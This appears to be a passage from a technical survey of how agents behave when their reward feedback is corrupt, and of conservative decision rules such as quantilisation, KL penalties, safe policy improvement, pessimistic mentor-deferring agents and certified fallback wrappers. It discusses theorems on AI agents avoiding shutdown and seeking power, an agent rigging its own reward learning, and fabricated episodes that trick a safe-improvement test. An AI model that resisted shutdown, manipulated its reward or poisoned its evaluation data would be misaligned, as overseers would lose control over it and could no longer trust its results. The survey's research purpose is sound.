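The most common objection to the reshuffling is that designers try to choose a good reward function, so the reshuffled versions are not all equally likely. Turner and colleagues accept this but add that designers may find it hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

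Thorstad (2026) takes the objection further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that does not mean he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to reassign the values so that he would favour crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues, if an agent that learns its values from reasonably well-chosen training accepts shutdown, that is not merely luck.

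This argument is good for agents with mostly sound feedback, but it is much weaker when the feedback is noise, because high readings then have no connection to good states. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a similar symmetry to represent ignorance of an agent's goals, and designers whose agent follows a broken sensor know about as little about what it will pursue. This comparison holds only if the noise is stable. If the sensor sends new random readings at every step, the readings for every state eventually average out to the same value, and the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

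Thorstad's other main objection also applies to noisy feedback. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or a capable agent would recognise that its states are all much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide all along. For a robot with a broken sensor, the relevant count is the number of distinct readings the sensor gives, so a thousand harmless states that all produce the same reading count as one.

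Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. As he says, the theorem falls well short of establishing that claim, because an agent with more options could use them for something harmless, such as saving whales. The choice between maximising the reward and falling back to a baseline policy depends on a weaker claim, that an agent following a stable but meaningless reward is less likely to stop than one acting at random. The house example supports this weaker claim if the rooms have different readings.

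A separate objection, which Turner himself made in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), is that trained agents may not maximise reward at all. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating pizza without eating any over eating pizza without the reward. He argues that the usual training methods do not by themselves produce such an agent, because reward changes an agent's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming its goal. The essay covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly using the rewards it receives. An agent that learns a model of its reward and then plans to maximise it is closer to what the theorem describes.

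Turner and Tadepalli extended the result beyond optimal policies to "retargetable" decision rules, which roughly means that changing the rewards can change what the agent chooses. Many rules that learn from experience are retargetable, but a baseline policy that ignores the reward is not, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such a policy to avoid the off switch.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to connect reward functions to trained agents. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of them at random. One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When tested with the coin elsewhere, it ignored the coin and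 went to the end.

Suppose such an agent arrives somewhere new, where it can shut down or move on to n states that it can revisit indefinitely. Training did not constrain the rewards for shutdown or for any of the n states. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of any of the n states gives a goal that makes carrying on optimal. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to n goals that favour carrying on, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals, or 90% when n is 9.

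Their proof applies even if all the training feedback was correct, because correct feedback about familiar states gives no information about unfamiliar ones. It assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, and that it cannot return to any state it saw in training. It also assumes that no reward is negative. In their model the agent receives the shutdown reward once but can collect the others repeatedly, so if every state carried a penalty, shutting down early could be optimal. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for research into how likely they are to hold. Thorstad objects mainly to the random choice of goal.

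### Incomplete objectives and steerable feedback

Biased feedback, unlike random feedback, favours a particular kind of mistake, and a maximiser keeps making that mistake as long as its observed reward keeps rising. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a common kind of bias, in which the objective leaves out some things people care about.

In their example, a system recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of these four values. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designers give the system an objective that includes only revenue and engagement.

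Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, so the true reward is 16. If the system raises the first pair together and lowers the second pair together, the true reward rises to its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The observed reward is still rising, so the system continues. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, diversity and well-being at 0, and a true reward of about 14.1, which is less than it started with.

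The loss stops there only because, with squares, pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. The general theorem instead assumes that lowering any attribute always frees resources for others. It also requires that a sufficiently large change in any direction makes the world impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. If an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough, full optimisation then pushes the true reward below any given level.

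The proof starts from the state with the highest observed reward among those with a true reward of at least u. From there, the agent can slightly lower an attribute missing from the objective and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. This increases the observed reward, so the new state must have a true reward below u. An agent that keeps optimising therefore ends up below u.

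The condition about large changes excludes some cases. If the true reward were revenue plus well-being, and the only limit were that the two add up to at most 10, the system could exchange well-being for revenue forever, one unit for one unit, and the true reward would stay at 10. The theorem applies where exchanges that are worthwhile at first eventually become harmful, for example because each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the last.

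When feedback is biased, m in the break-even formula becomes the true reward of the corrupted optimum, which may be far below that of an average action. If the corrupted optimum is worth −1 and the baseline 0.5, maximising is better only when c, now the probability that the feedback is biased, is below 0.25. But biased feedback can also contain information that noise lacks. The recommender improved matters all the way from 16 to 20, so an agent that stopped at the right moment would have done better than one that never started, though it would need another source of information to know when to stop.

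An agent can also create a bias by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

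A chess example shows that feedback can appear balanced and still be open to manipulation. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black. The agent normally gets a reward for winning, but before the toss it can choose to reverse the reward. Either way, the reward is for a white win half the time and for a black win half the time, so the average goal does not change. Because losing on purpose is much easier than winning, the agent reverses the reward and then loses. An agent that moved at random would at least not try to lose.

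### What a safe baseline has to assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that might do unlimited damage to a missing attribute in exchange for a tiny gain in observed reward. Under maximin, people should switch it off immediately, which yields a change of exactly 0. They call this result unsatisfying, and it also depends on their model's assumption that nothing changes once the robot stops. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) explicitly makes the equivalent assumption that immediate shutdown has an expected value of zero or more. The proof that people benefit on average from an assistant that accepts shutdown requires this assumption. Designers have to make it true, and how they can do so depends on the baseline and the environment.

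#### Random action

A random policy is safe if no available action does serious harm and no sequence of harmless actions adds up to harm. A kitchen with a lit stove does not meet these conditions. If one action in twenty knocks a pan off the stove, a robot that takes fifty random actions has about a 92% chance of knocking off at least one pan. A later section describes a simulated grid in which acting randomly is worse than maximising the corrupted reward.

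The safety of a random policy also depends on which actions the designers let it choose from. A robot that picks at random between vacuuming, mopping and dusting is fairly safe, mostly because its designers limited it to competent, tested routines. If the same robot picked at random between motor commands, it could fall down the stairs.

#### Inaction

Inaction is safe if the environment stays acceptable without the agent, as it often does with a cleaning robot. But if the agent is driving a car on a highway, an example from Lindner and colleagues, doing nothing is likely to cause a crash.

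Researchers have examined inaction most closely in work on impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing its environment more than its task requires. Lindner and colleagues write the agent's reward as R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, s′). Here R_spec is the reward the designers specified, s is the actual state, s′ is the state a baseline policy would have produced, d measures the difference between the two states, and λ scales the penalty. If R_spec is pure noise, only the penalty still carries information, so the choice of s′ matters more than usual.

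With an inaction baseline that starts from the initial state, s′ is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Lindner and colleagues describe an example from Krakovna and colleagues, in which an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

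Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from the previous state onwards. The agent then has no reason to put the vase back, but it also has no reason to undo real side effects. In another example by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the penalty measure includes the future breakage, the agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it.

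Krakovna and colleagues suggested returning to the initial-state baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end, that a large enough reward could make the agent ignore later side effects, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They consider the problem unsolved.

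The measure of difference has also changed. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, counts the states the agent could reach under the baseline but no longer can. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, measures how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals changes. Both treat a broken vase as worse than a moved one. Neither makes inaction safe in the car, because both take the baseline as given. Where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, almost any action produces a big difference from doing nothing. The agent then either stops doing its task or, with a smaller λ, may cause serious side effects.

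An impact measure uses inaction only as a point of comparison, and Nayebi's version even excludes "do nothing" from the actions the agent can choose. An agent that falls back on inaction has to carry it out, so a baseline that works well enough in a formula may still be unsafe to follow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a stricter limit on impact, under which the agent may not change anything that its objective leaves out. If the objective is right about everything it includes, any gain in observed reward is also a gain in true reward. In the recommender example, however, the agent cannot improve anything while keeping diversity and well-being at 7, so the true reward stays at 16 instead of reaching 20. The agent also needs a list of everything it must not change, which is close to the information that was missing.

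#### Imitating a trusted policy

An agent that copies a trusted person can keep working, and if it copies well, b is roughly what that person would achieve. This is safe only if the person is competent, the agent's situation resembles those in which it observed the person, the agent has access to the information the person used, and the records of the person's behaviour are uncorrupted.

A hospital robot might learn from a nurse to bring a certain drug at eight o'clock. The nurse checks each patient's chart for allergies first, but the robot cannot read the charts. It would copy the delivery correctly and harm the first allergic patient, even though the nurse never made a mistake.

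Small errors can also build up. An imitator that makes the wrong move in 1% of steps has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a hundred steps. That mistake may put it in a situation the trusted person never got into, where it has no example to follow. Asking a mentor for help in new situations, which the next section covers, avoids some of this but requires an available mentor.

#### The last approved version

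Going back to an earlier version of the agent is appealing because somebody has already seen it work, but this assumes that whoever approved it had sound evidence and that the environment has not changed much since. For example, a family may have approved a vacuuming routine that crosses the living-room floor quickly, which was safe until their baby learned to crawl.

Designers also need to know when the corruption began. If a sensor failed in March and they approved a version in April because of its excellent scores, restoring that version brings back the behaviour that the faulty sensor rewarded. They need a separate record, such as a maintenance log or an audit from before March, to work out when the sensor failed. An older version is more likely to have been approved on sound evidence, but the environment has had more time to change since then.

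## Theory: decision rules that limit how far an agent departs from its baseline

Designers who have a fairly safe baseline can choose among several decision rules that fall between following it exactly and maximising the observed reward. These rules let feedback move the agent away from the baseline by a limited amount, or only after a check. The agent gets part of a maximiser's gain if the feedback is sound, and usually loses less than a maximiser if it is corrupt. Most of these rules have a setting that controls the size of the departure, and designers have to choose that setting using information other than the feedback.

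### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers*. The quantiliser starts from a baseline that picks actions at random with known probabilities, for example by copying what people usually do. It ranks these actions by observed reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability, and picks among them at random, using the baseline's relative probabilities. With q = 0.1 and a thousand equally likely plans for cleaning a house, it picks at random from the hundred plans with the highest observed reward. With q = 1 it follows the baseline, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the baseline might take.

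No action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantiliser as under the baseline. For any cost that is never negative, the quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. Suppose one of the thousand plans floods the house, which costs 1, so the baseline's expected cost is 0.001. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.01, and it reaches this limit if the feedback ranks that plan among the best hundred. A maximiser would flood the house every time if the feedback ranked that plan first.

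The bound holds under total corruption because its proof doesn't use the feedback. If the feedback is pure noise, the quantiliser picks from a random hundred plans and its expected cost stays at 0.001. But the bound is useful only if the baseline's expected cost is low. If that were 0.2, the bound would be 2, which rules nothing out when the worst possible cost is 1.

A moderate q can be a good compromise because lowering q further brings smaller and smaller gains while the risk keeps growing. If true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the baseline's plans and the feedback is sound, the quantiliser's average reward is 1 − q/2. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that average from 0.95 to 0.995, but it also raises the limit on expected cost, 0.001/q, from 0.01 to 0.1. Designers who want to minimise the sum of the shortfall under sound feedback and the worst expected cost under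 corrupt feedback, q/2 + 0.001/q, would set q to about 0.045.

Designers also have to decide whether the agent ranks single moves or complete plans. In the earlier valve example, a random baseline has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making the ten two-way choices that flood the house. Suppose corrupt feedback favours the valve. A robot that quantilises each move separately with q = 1/2 always takes the favoured move, so it always floods the house. Each of the ten choices doubles the probability of flooding, which raises it from 1/1,024 to 1. If the robot instead quantilises over complete ten-move plans, it picks at random from the 512 top-ranked plans and floods the house with a probability of at most 1/512.

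### Quantilising over states

Everitt and colleagues adapted quantilisation to corrupt rewards. Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

Their guarantee assumes that at most k of the n states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay in it, and that good states are common. More exactly, for any level x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of the states may have a true reward below x. At least (1 − δ)n states then pass the threshold, and at most k of them are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt ones are worth 0 and the others are worth δ, so the agent's average true reward is at least

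δ × (1 − k/((1 − δ)n)).

This is largest when δ = 1 − √(k/n), which gives a regret per step of at most 1 − (1 − √(k/n))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06, whereas an ordinary maximiser can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. The limit rises to 0.19 with 1% corrupt and to 0.75 with 25% corrupt. If every state may be corrupt, the formula sets δ to 0, so the agent picks any state at random, as a random baseline would. The regret limit is then 1, which guarantees nothing.

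Choosing at random helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser prefers, like the shower with the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues point out that random choice would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

The agent has to randomise over states rather than actions. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Agents that use common methods of randomising actions spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. An agent that picks randomly between the two states goes to each half the time. Picking at random from the policies with the highest observed reward fails similarly, because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The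 general version of the agent therefore chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states. Everitt and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use, because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and with a "softmax" version that chooses actions with higher estimates more often. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

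| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile and did worse than an agent that stood still on an empty tile. The quantiliser usually did much better, but its results varied widely between runs because it could still settle on the corrupt tile. The formula gives δ = 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25, but this was the best setting only when the grid had four goal tiles. The grid has few good tiles, so it breaks the theorem's assumption that good states are common. The result for δ = 0.8 with one goal tile is puzzling, since an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would average 0.45.

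### Regularisation toward a reference policy

Instead of excluding low-ranked actions, designers can charge the agent for changing the baseline's probabilities. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions a that the agent takes, where π is the agent's policy and π₀ is the baseline. It is 0 when the two policies are the same and grows as the agent favours actions that the baseline rarely takes. The agent maximises its expected reward minus β times the divergence. For a single decision, the best policy is

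π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

where r(a) is the observed reward and the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the baseline takes a safe action with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.1, and corrupt feedback scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, the harmful action gets a weight of 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 against 0.9 for the safe one, so the agent takes the harmful action with probability of about 0.23. That probability is 0.11 with β = 10 and 0.94 with β = 0.2. The agent's policy approaches the baseline as β grows without limit, and approaches maximising the corrupt reward as β falls towards 0.

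If observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the baseline. This gives the same kind of guarantee as quantilisation, with exp(1/β) in place of 1/q. Expected harm is at most about 1.1 times the baseline's for β = 10, 2.7 times for β = 1 and 148 times for β = 0.2. The guarantee holds only if observed rewards are bounded. If a fault raises the harmful action's observed reward from 1 to 50, an agent with β = 10 takes that action with probability 0.94, the same as with β = 0.2 and an observed reward of 1.

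*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), which combines learned robot policies with existing controllers, warns that a KL-regularised objective offers limited safety guarantees during training. It also warns that a hard limit on divergence from the baseline can keep an agent from behaving well if the baseline is poor. A penalty lets the agent move further from the baseline as training progresses, which helps when the reward is right and does harm when it is wrong.

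#### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied unbounded reward errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Errors are heavy-tailed if, roughly, their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. They showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high observed reward with almost no KL divergence from the baseline, without earning more true reward than the baseline does.

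For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² under the baseline. An agent could follow the baseline 99.9% of the time and otherwise produce outputs whose error exceeds a million, which the baseline produces once in 10¹² attempts. The agent's divergence from the baseline would be only about 0.02, but its average observed reward would rise by at least 1,000. If errors above x instead had probability exp(−x), the same divergence would allow errors of about 28 and raise the average by only about 0.03.

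In this example the agent still behaves like its baseline 99.9% of the time, so it is usually useless despite its excellent score. The outcome is worse if the other 0.1% of its outputs are dangerous. A later section covers measurements of how far language models can optimise a learned reward before the true reward falls.

#### A learned baseline

Designers often lack the trusted policy itself and have only a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that a KL penalty may then fail to constrain a capable agent, because a predictor must give some probability to behaviour it has not been able to rule out, especially in new situations.

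Suppose a Bayesian predictor assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that a nurse would press a certain button at every step if a new alarm sounded. The alarm has never sounded, so no observation counts against the hypothesis. Once it sounds, each time the agent presses the button, the predictor assigns a higher probability to the hypothesis and to further presses. The agent's total divergence from the predictor is therefore at most ln 1,000, about 6.9, however long it keeps pressing. If the real nurse would press the button only 1% of the time, the agent's divergence from the nurse's actual policy over a hundred presses would be 100 × ln 100, about 460.

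The paper proposes replacing the ordinary predictor with a pessimistic one that can ask for help. This predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the trusted person gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the pessimistic predictor uses 0.7 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of asking the person. As long as the person's true policy is among the credible models, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than that policy does, so the penalty is at least as large as it would be with the true policy.

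The paper sums up the ordinary rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" and the new one as "Don't do anything I might never do". It acknowledges that a continuing need for human oversight may be a serious drawback. Neither rule detects corrupt rewards, and designers who trust the reward less still have to raise β.

### Safe policy improvement

Another approach is to keep the old policy unless a test shows that a new one is better. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe methods that promise

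Pr(J(new policy) ≥ J(old policy)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where J is a policy's expected total reward and δ is typically 0.05 or 0.01. If the test fails, the algorithm returns the old policy, and some versions report "no solution found". An algorithm that never changed anything would meet the guarantee, so designers also want one that often finds improvements.

The test uses records of the old policy to estimate how well the new one would do. It gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would make more likely. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the ten actions in an episode, that episode gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The test averages the weighted rewards and subtracts a margin of b√(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of episodes and b is the largest possible weighted reward. The new policy passes if the result is at least as high as the old policy's expected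 reward.

With little data the margin is large, so the algorithm keeps the old policy. This is a good response to missing data, but false data can make the algorithm accept a worse policy. Ozisik and Thomas added fabricated episodes to 1,500 genuine ones, giving each fabricated episode the largest possible weight and a perfect reward. They tested this in a small grid and in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the policy helps to set insulin doses. The new policies scored lower than the old ones, with 0.728 against 0.797 in the grid and 0.145 against 0.218 in the simulator.

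Forty-nine fabricated episodes were enough to make the standard test accept the worse policy in both tasks. With δ = 0.05 and about 1,500 episodes, the margin is roughly 3% of b, while k false episodes raise the average by bk/(1,500 + k). False episodes therefore overcome the margin once they make up about 3% of the data, as 49 do, however large b is. A more accurate version of the test divides by the sum of the weights, so one false episode with an enormous weight can determine almost the whole estimate. A single false episode was enough to make this version accept the worse policy in both tasks.

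The proposed remedy, an algorithm named Panacea, caps the weights. In the diabetes simulator, its strictest setting for the more accurate test raised the number of false episodes needed to fool the test from 1 to 65. When the setting was too loose, one false episode was still enough. Panacea needs an upper limit on the number of corrupt episodes, and lower caps make it return the old policy more often. If every episode may be corrupt, the only safe test is one that rejects every new policy.

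Two NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* raised fair objections. One noted that the attack is a worst case and that real data errors might do much less damage. The other regretted that the paper leaves out safe-improvement methods that have no explicit test, and guessed that these would not be robust at all.

The test compares observed rewards, so a faulty sensor can let a bad policy pass even without an attacker. If the old policy sometimes takes the cleaning robot into the shower, where the sensor wrongly gives a reward of 1, the records will accurately include that corrupt reward. A new policy that stays in the shower can then pass the test.

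### Pessimism and asking for help

A pessimistic agent restricts itself by assuming the worst about what it doesn't know, rather than by limiting how far it moves from its baseline, as the rules so far do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible worlds. It takes the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold h, such as 95%, then applies maximin to only those worlds, choosing the policy whose worst expected reward across them is highest.

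A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it can let a mentor decide, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

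Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls towards 0. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. The designers don't have to describe the event, but it must be one that a program of limited complexity could recognise from the agent's history.

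Like the No Free Lunch theorem, the proof uses two worlds that look the same so far. One is the real world, and the other is a twin in which every reward after some event, such as a flood, is 0. Until there is a flood, every observation is equally likely in both, so evidence never favours the real world. If h is high enough, the agent still considers the twin possible and expects no reward from any plan that causes a flood. It therefore picks another plan or asks the mentor. If the agent initially gives the twin probability w, the chance that it never causes the first flood is at least 1 − (1 − h)/w. With w = 0.001, a guarantee of 99% requires h = 0.99999.

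Under total corruption, the result about unprecedented events still holds because it doesn't need the observed reward to be accurate, but the result about matching the mentor may be worthless because it concerns observed reward. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin, and the agent receives 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. If those rewards are corrupt, the agent has stopped matching a good mentor. Steady positive rewards also lead the agent to stop asking for help, since a worst-case value of 0 makes it hand over to the mentor only finitely many times.

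A precedent can also be misleading. A cleaning robot whose mentor never enters the shower will probably stay out of it, but if the mentor goes in to scrub the tiles, standing there is no longer new. The theorem also requires the true world to be among those the agent considers, and Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of worlds. They mention Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

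*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, both the rate of asking and the agent's regret can approach 0. The mentor has to choose well in either case. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who only supervises may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions.

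### Rewards that never arrive

Sometimes the agent knows that a reward is missing, for example because its owner is away. Parisi and colleagues introduced a model of this in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024). In their model, the environment produces a reward at every step, but a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The agent may be able to affect the monitor, for instance by waiting until its owner comes home.

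*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour and colleagues, 2025) applies maximin to rewards that can never be observed. It assigns each of these rewards its lowest possible value, and its algorithm converges to the policy with the best guaranteed result. If the owner scores the kitchen but never the attic, the robot cleans only the kitchen, even if the attic matters more.

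Designers could treat corrupt feedback the same way by marking every reading they distrust as missing. If they distrust every reading, all policies have the same worst case, so the rule favours none of them and designers need a baseline to break the tie.

### Untrusted advice

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which an algorithm receives a forecast of unknown quality. In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how many days the season will last. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight.

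In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2018), Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar added a forecast of the number of skiing days and a setting λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least b days, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ, with both rounded up. The cost is at most 1 + λ times the best possible if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong.

With b = 10 and λ = 0.5, a skier who expects a long season rents for 4 days and buys on day 5, paying 4 + 10 = 14 in total. The best possible total is 10 if the season is long and 5 if it ends on day 5. A skier who trusted the forecast completely would buy on day 1 and pay 10, which is the best possible for a long season but ten times the best possible if the season lasts one day. Trusting a forecast of a short season completely is even riskier, because a skier who never buys can go on paying rent without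 limit.

| λ | Limit if the forecast is right | Limit if the forecast may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

With λ = 1, the skier follows the baseline and buys on day b whatever the forecast. A skier who believes the forecast is worthless should choose this setting, since any lower λ only weakens the guarantee. This problem is easier than total corruption in one respect, because the skier knows what skis truly cost to buy and to rent. An agent with a totally corrupt reward doesn't know its own costs, so it may be unable to construct a baseline with such a guarantee.

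### A wrapper around a certified fallback

Control engineers sometimes have a controller that is proven to bring a system into a set of goal states and keep it there, for example by swinging a pendulum upright, but that does not perform very well. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines such a controller with a learned policy that may perform better but has no guarantee.

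The wrapper uses the learned policy's critic, a trained estimate of how much reward the policy will collect from the current state. It stores a reference value, initially the critic's estimate for the starting state. When the critic's current estimate exceeds the reference by at least a threshold ν, the wrapper uses the learned policy for that step and updates the reference. Otherwise, it uses the learned policy with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback in the remaining cases. By default, it always uses the fallback once the system is in the goal set.

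The guarantee comes from limiting how often the learned policy can act. If the critic starts at 0 and can never exceed 50, and ν is 5, the reference can rise at most ten times. The probabilities of the extra random choices add up to a finite number, so those also stop eventually. From then on the fallback acts alone and brings the system to the goal with at least its original probability. The critic needs an upper limit, which designers can impose by cutting off higher values, but the theorem holds even if corrupt rewards have made its estimates worthless.

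Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper in four simulated tasks, using learned policies from poor, middling and good stages of training. The two strictest of its six modes reached the goal in all 100 trials of every task at every stage. Looser modes let the learned policy act for more steps and sometimes ran out of time. With a poorly trained pendulum policy, the loosest mode reached the goal in only 2% of trials, because the guarantee covers only reaching the goal eventually and each trial had a fixed length.

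With good learned policies, the wrapper earned significantly more reward than the fallback alone in 23 of 24 comparisons (four tasks, six modes each). With poor ones, it earned significantly less in 15 of 24 and more in only one. In a task where an underwater vehicle had to avoid a contaminated zone, the second-strictest mode always reached the goal with a poor learned policy, but its average score was −1,889, against −660 for the fallback. The learned policy alone scored −5,824 and reached the goal in 5% of trials.

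They also added random noise to the critic of the good policies, using only the strictest mode. The system reached the goal in every trial, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 200 times the threshold. At that level the underwater vehicle's average score fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly the fallback's score. One likely reason is that a single high reading raises the reference, so later readings rarely exceed it. Performing about as well as the fallback is close to what designers would want from an agent whose information has become useless. However, the test covered only random noise in the critic, not systematic bias in the reward used for training.

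Reaching the goal also does not guarantee safety along the way. Malaniya and colleagues state that their results don't show that the agent avoids collisions or stays within other limits. The method is therefore most useful where the goal is easy to specify, a proven controller exists and a detour does little harm.

### What designers have to supply

The rules differ in what information they need in advance and in whether they return to the baseline by themselves or only if someone changes a setting.

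| Rule | What designers must supply | What happens if all feedback is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilisation over a baseline | A baseline with low expected cost, and q | Expected cost stays within 1/q times the baseline's |
| Quantilisation over states | A limit on the number of corrupt states, and many good states | The agent picks a state at random if the limit allows for total corruption |
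| KL regularisation | A trusted baseline, β and a limit on observed rewards | The agent still departs from the baseline by an amount that depends on β |
| Safe policy improvement | A tested old policy and mostly sound records | The agent keeps the old policy if evidence is thin, but false records can mislead it |
| Pessimism with a mentor | A competent mentor and a set of worlds that includes the real one | The agent probably avoids unprecedented events but may drift from the mentor |
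| Worst-case treatment of missing rewards | The lowest possible reward, and which rewards are missing | All policies tie, so the agent needs a baseline |
| Untrusted advice in ski rental | True prices and λ | Cost stays within 1 + 1/λ times the best possible |
| Wrapper with a fallback | A controller proven to reach the goal, and an upper limit on the critic | The fallback eventually takes over |

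Quantilisation and KL regularisation are easier to apply where nobody can prove that a controller works, because they need only a baseline that is usually acceptable. However, their settings are fixed, so an agent whose feedback becomes totally corrupt keeps departing from the baseline as far as q or β allows. The wrapper returns to its fallback without having to detect corruption, but it does so even when the learned policy is excellent. An agent needs a trusted check, such as the audits Ghasemi and Crowley use, to fall back only when its feedback is bad.

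## Simulations in which all evaluators are corrupt

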